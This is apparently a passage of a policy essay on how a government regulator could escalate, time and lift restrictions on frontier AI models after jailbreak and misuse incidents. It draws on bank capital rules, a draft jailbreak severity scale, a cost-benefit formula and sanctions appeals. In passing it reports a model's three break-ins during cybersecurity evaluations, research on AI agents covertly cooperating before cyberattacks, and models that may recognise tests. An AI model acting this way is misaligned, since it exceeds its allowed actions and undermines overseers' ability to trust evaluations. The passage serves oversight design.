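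The evidence for the pyramid is mixed. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a systematic review, found 24 cases in which researchers had evaluated the approach. It did worse than the alternatives in six cases and better in eight, though four of those eight had no supporting figures. In the other ten, the result depended on how officials applied it, or there was no clear difference.

The theory may also have had few fair tests, because regulators don't always follow it. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations. They found little sign of tit for tat. Where it did occur, they found slight evidence that it changed companies' behavior, but not their attitudes to the rules.

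The approach seems to work better when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly and the company knows what will happen if it refuses, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a shorter account of the same review. Leading AI developers meet the first condition fairly well, because there are only a few of them and they talk to the same officials about one model after another. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department went from a phone call to a licence requirement in an afternoon, and there was no published list of steps from which Anthropic could tell what a refusal would lead to.

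The pyramid ranks responses by how the company behaves, but a cooperative company can own a very dangerous model. This gap matters more for AI than for nursing homes. If a jailbreak lets anyone get a workable design for a pathogen, the regulator can't wait to see whether the developer is acting in good faith.

### What banks show about fixed triggers

Congress took a different approach to banks in 1991, when it created a system called *prompt corrective action* that gave supervisors less freedom to delay. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors had let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion. The new system sorts banks by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the public insurance fund have to.

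| Category | Capital | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a recovery plan and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Supervisors must also take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
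| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Supervisors normally close the bank within 90 days |

The table leaves out several other ratios that banks must meet. Because of the rules, banks know what will happen at each level, and supervisors find it harder to put off unpopular decisions.

But the system often acted too late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2011 that every bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital and failed since 2008 had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, the losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through it. Capital is a late signal because it falls only when a bank records its losses, which may be years after it made the bad loans. Supervisors had often noticed the risky lending earlier.

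Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when it failed in March 2023. Its capital ratio didn't reflect large losses on its long-term bonds, and customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Supervisors had 31 open findings about weaknesses at the bank, but none automatically led to a restriction.

A fixed trigger is safer as a minimum than as a precondition. The regulator must act if a model crosses the threshold, but it should also be free to act earlier if it can show good evidence of danger.

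### Triggers for AI models

#### Evaluation results

A regulator can use test results as a warning before anyone has misused a model, as developers already do. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body for leading developers, describes the usual system, in which a company sets a capability threshold, tests whether its model has reached it, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published such policies.

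These thresholds trigger action by the company, which also chooses them and usually runs the tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have government agencies set common hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would be modeled on the American categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

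*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to release it publicly. The thresholds and the consequences of crossing them don't have to be secret, even if the test questions may have to be. If the thresholds are secret, companies can't use them to spot and fix problems early, as banks can with their categories.

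An alarming test result is stronger evidence than a reassuring one. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, while a model that fails may have been tested poorly or may have recognised the test. So a regulator can reasonably act on one alarming result but shouldn't lift a restriction because of a single reassuring one.

#### Incidents

Incidents are harder to dispute than test scores, but like bank capital, they are a late sign of trouble. They can also go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company discovered Claude's three break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led it to search records of its past tests.

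A regulator that punishes every reported incident would give companies a reason not to look for incidents. It would do better to make looking compulsory and to respond mildly to a company that reports its own incident quickly and fixes the cause. Similarly, since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has greatly reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

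#### The severity of a jailbreak

The existence of a jailbreak is a poor trigger for escalation because testers find jailbreaks in almost every model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. A regulator has to know how serious a particular jailbreak is.

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

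- **Capability gain.** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, that could have severe consequences.
- **Breadth.** On how many different offensive tasks does the same technique work? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation.** Once attackers know the technique, how little effort and skill with language models do they need to launch an attack?
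- **Discoverability.** How easily can attackers get the technique? A public one gets the full score. One that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The assessor adds the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if one output is dangerous enough on its own, but may never lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

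Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because any scanner detects the flaw.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger, as on a logarithmic scale. But a secret, one-off technique that yields an expert-level exploit could score 4, 0, 0 and 0, the same total as a mediocre technique that scores 1 on every question. Both would then get the same level unless the assessor used the right to raise it for one of them.

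By Anthropic's account, Amazon's June finding would probably have scored CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same thing. That comparison can end the scoring, and Anthropic also used it to argue against the order. Officials who feared the underlying model might object that a small jailbreak can be an early sign of a bigger one, which the scale counts only if the assessor chooses to raise the level. The scale can still be useful despite these objections, but somebody other than the developer should do the scoring.

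CNAS proposes scoring jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All but depth resemble Anthropic's questions. Depth measures whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, for a whole conversation or for an agent working through a long task, which matters for cyberattacks because they usually take many steps. CNAS also wants a standing government process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other developers' models, the comparison that Anthropic had to make for itself in June.

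Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar rating system by November. It borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which grades software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that Anthropic explicitly modelled its scale on the same system. Security teams have learned that a high score doesn't mean anyone will attack, because criminals exploit only a small share of known flaws. The US government therefore also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are using, and federal agencies usually have two or three weeks to fix them. An AI regulator could likewise shorten every deadline when misuse is confirmed.

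Scores also depend on people reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, but its programme doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, and most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*.

### Should the regulator act if other models can do the same?

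Maldonado thinks that before the government restricts an American hosted model, it should have to show that open-weight or foreign models don't already offer the same capability. If they do, the restriction adds no security and sends users to models that no American authority can patch or monitor. Anthropic's scale similarly gives no weight to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do.

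This would be too strong as an absolute rule. A substitute may be much less reliable than the restricted model, and an attacker may not know which substitute works or may lack the computing power to run it. If every developer could avoid restriction by pointing to its competitors' models, no regulator could ever restrict the first model in a group, even if restricting all of them would work.

The availability of substitutes should lower the estimated benefit of an order without ruling it out. If there are only two or three substitutes and all are hosted in the same country, the regulator can restrict them together. If the substitute is an open-weight model, the order will do little, and the government should probably spend its effort on helping likely victims. CNAS similarly recommends that the government help harden the systems attackers are likely to target.

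### Weighing the harm against the cost

A regulator can compare measures with a simple formula:

net benefit = H × b × (1 − s) − C

H is the expected harm over some period, such as a month, if the government does nothing. b is the share of that harm the measure blocks, and s is the share of blocked users who find a substitute. C is the loss to legitimate users over the same period. The term b × (1 − s) is the same reduction in misuse as in the leakage formula, with b in place of 1 − δ and 1 − s in place of τ.

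As an invented example, suppose a capability block stops 90% of the harm at a cost of 5, vetted access stops 95% at a cost of 20, and full suspension stops all of it at a cost of 60.

| Measure | H = 100, s = 0.5 | H = 1,000, s = 0 | H = 1,000, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability block | **40** | 895 | 445 |
| Vetted access | 27.5 | 930 | **455** |
| Full suspension | −10 | **940** | 440 |

In the first case, the capability block prevents 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 units of harm and costs 5, for a net benefit of 40. Full suspension prevents 50 units but costs 60, so it is worse than doing nothing. In the second case, the harm is ten times as large and nobody finds a substitute, so suspension is the best option, though by only 10 units. In the third case, the harm is just as large as in the second, but half of the blocked users switch to another model, which makes suspension the worst of the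 three options.

The best choice depends on H × (1 − s), the harm that an order could prevent. Suspension blocks 5 percentage points more of this harm than vetted access does but costs 40 more, so it is better only if 0.05 × H × (1 − s) is greater than 40, meaning the preventable harm exceeds 800. By the same reasoning, vetted access is better than the capability block above 300, and the capability block is better than doing nothing above about 5.6. Full suspension is the best choice only when the harm is very large and substitutes are scarce. Even in the second case, vetted access would be better if C were 75 instead of 60 because hospitals depended on the model.

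The formula can also justify easing off, even if the developer has fixed nothing. Suppose the government suspends a model when H is 1,000 and there are no substitutes. Three months later, half of the blocked users could switch to a rival model, so vetted access becomes the best measure. Once 80% could switch, the preventable harm is 200, and a capability block is enough.

H is the hardest number to estimate because, for a rare catastrophe, it is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing a million units gives an H of 1,000, and a one-in-10,000 chance gives 100. With no substitutes, the first estimate favours suspension and the second a capability block, but no current test can reliably tell those probabilities apart. The formula still helps to show where people disagree. In June, officials were in effect claiming that H was high and s was low, and Anthropic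 was claiming the opposite.

A regulator can also easily overestimate b by counting attackers instead of harm. Suppose 90 amateurs cause a tenth of the harm and 10 professionals cause the rest. A filter that stops every amateur and no professional blocks 90% of attackers but only 10% of the harm. With b at 10%, the net benefit of the block in the first case in the table would fall from 40 to zero. Professionals are also the most likely to find a substitute.

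Restrictions can also increase the harm by taking a tool away from defenders. If hospitals use the model to find flaws in their own systems, C should include the attacks they would have prevented with it.

### When to act hard and early

Going up the pyramid one step at a time takes weeks, and some harms happen faster. A regulator can't take back a pathogen design or stolen model weights once someone has them, so in these cases escalating after the first disaster is too late.

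With the invented numbers, two weeks of talks with no restriction would allow about 467 units of harm if H is 1,000, nobody finds a substitute, and harm arrives evenly over the month. If the regulator suspended the model for those two weeks, legitimate users would lose 28 units. If H is 100 and half find a substitute, suspension would prevent about 23 units of harm and legitimate users would still lose 28, so the regulator shouldn't suspend the model. But a capability block for the same two weeks would prevent 21 units of harm, and legitimate users would lose only about 2. A temporary filter can therefore be worth using during talks, even for a moderate danger, if the developer can build one quickly and it doesn't block too much.

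Strict enforcement at the start can also help a regulator whom companies don't take seriously. In China's Jiangsu province, local officials enforced new energy-efficiency rules strictly at first and relaxed once they knew the companies and their plans. Researchers found that energy savings increased. Regulatory Frontlines suggests that where the rule of law is weak, companies may see a friendly regulator as easy to manipulate, so officials may need to "go hard, go early". A developer that doubts a new AI regulator's powers might react the same way in any country.

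The main argument against harsh early action is that officials are often wrong early on, when they know least. In June, the government acted on a report that security specialists later found unimpressive. Maldonado also warns that companies may share less if cooperating leads to recalls. After Amazon told the government about a jailbreak, a product that Amazon itself sells went offline, which is unlikely to encourage other companies to report problems.

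The danger should determine the regulator's first step, and the company's conduct should influence later steps. If the possible harm is slow or repairable, the regulator can start with a request and a deadline. If it is fast and irreversible, the regulator should start with the mildest measure that reliably stops it, which may mean suspending the model if no filter works. Because that decision rests on little evidence, the measure should lapse within days or weeks unless new tests support it.

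### Notice and time to fix

A developer can only fix a problem it understands, so a notice should describe the dangerous behaviour, include the prompts that produced it, and state the test the repair must pass. Officials may have to protect a source, but they can usually share the jailbreak without saying who found it.

Software security has useful precedents for deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Ninety days is too long for a severe jailbreak, and seven may be too short, since Anthropic needed about two weeks to build a classifier for one technique. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms how severe they are, which suggests that developers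 can take a crude first step much sooner.

A regulator could combine the severity scale with such deadlines, for instance like this:

| Severity | Immediate measure | Time for a full repair |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 | None | 90 days |
| CJS-2 | Written notice | 30 days |
| CJS-3 | Broad temporary filter within 24 hours | 14 days |
| CJS-4 | Vetted access, or suspension if no filter works | 14 days, with new tests before any extension |

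These numbers are also invented. The regulator should be able to shorten the deadlines if attackers are already using the jailbreak. If the repair fails, the regulator moves to the next measure. A developer that completes the repair before the deadline should have its restriction lifted early, because otherwise it has little reason to hurry.

### Appeal, expiry and removal from the list

People on sanctions lists have fought for decades over how to get off them. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. In 2008 the EU's top court ruled against the freeze because nobody had shown him the evidence. Partly because of such cases, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda list in 2009, who gathers information from governments, talks to the petitioner, and makes a recommendation. Since 2011,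 a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep the listing or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Most completed petitions have succeeded. The UN removed Kadi in 2012.

An AI regulator could borrow two features of the Ombudsperson's process. A reviewer with a security clearance can examine secret evidence that the developer isn't allowed to see. And if officials miss their deadline, the reviewer's recommendation takes effect, so they can't prolong a restriction by doing nothing. But the Ombudsperson's process usually takes more than six months, and a developer would need an answer within a week or two. The restriction could stay in force during the review if the harm it is meant to prevent would be irreversible. In other cases the reviewer should be able to pause it.

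An expiry date puts the burden on whoever wants a sanction to continue. The UN's embargo on Iraq had no end date, so lifting it required a new resolution, which any permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Council limited its 2000 arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to twelve months, so a permanent member could have vetoed an extension but not the embargo's end. The Council didn't renew it, and it lapsed the following year.

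Renewal can become a formality, however. The EU has extended its economic sanctions on Russia every six months or so for more than a decade, though perhaps for good reasons. Before renewing a restriction, an AI regulator should have to repeat the original test on the current version of the model, check what competing models can now do, and publish the result.

When an order should end depends on its aim. An order meant to make a developer repair something should end when the repair passes the test. An order meant to slow attackers should end when the danger has shrunk, for instance because software makers have fixed the flaws or because attackers can easily use something else. The developer can't bring about either change alone, so it shouldn't have to prove that they have happened, and the regulator should check for them at every renewal.

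A repair may also fail after a few weeks, when users find a new jailbreak. An AI regulator could therefore keep testing the model for three months after lifting a restriction. Under bank rules, a parent company's guarantee of a weak bank's recovery plan similarly lasts until the bank has had adequate capital for four quarters in a row.

A regulator will be more willing to ease off if it can quickly restore the measure. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lifted UN sanctions but included a "snapback", under which any one party could bring them back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Lutnick reserved a similar power over Fable 5, which he can use if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic can avoid the first condition, but the second could mean almost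 anything, and a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model again would want to know which circumstances he had in mind.
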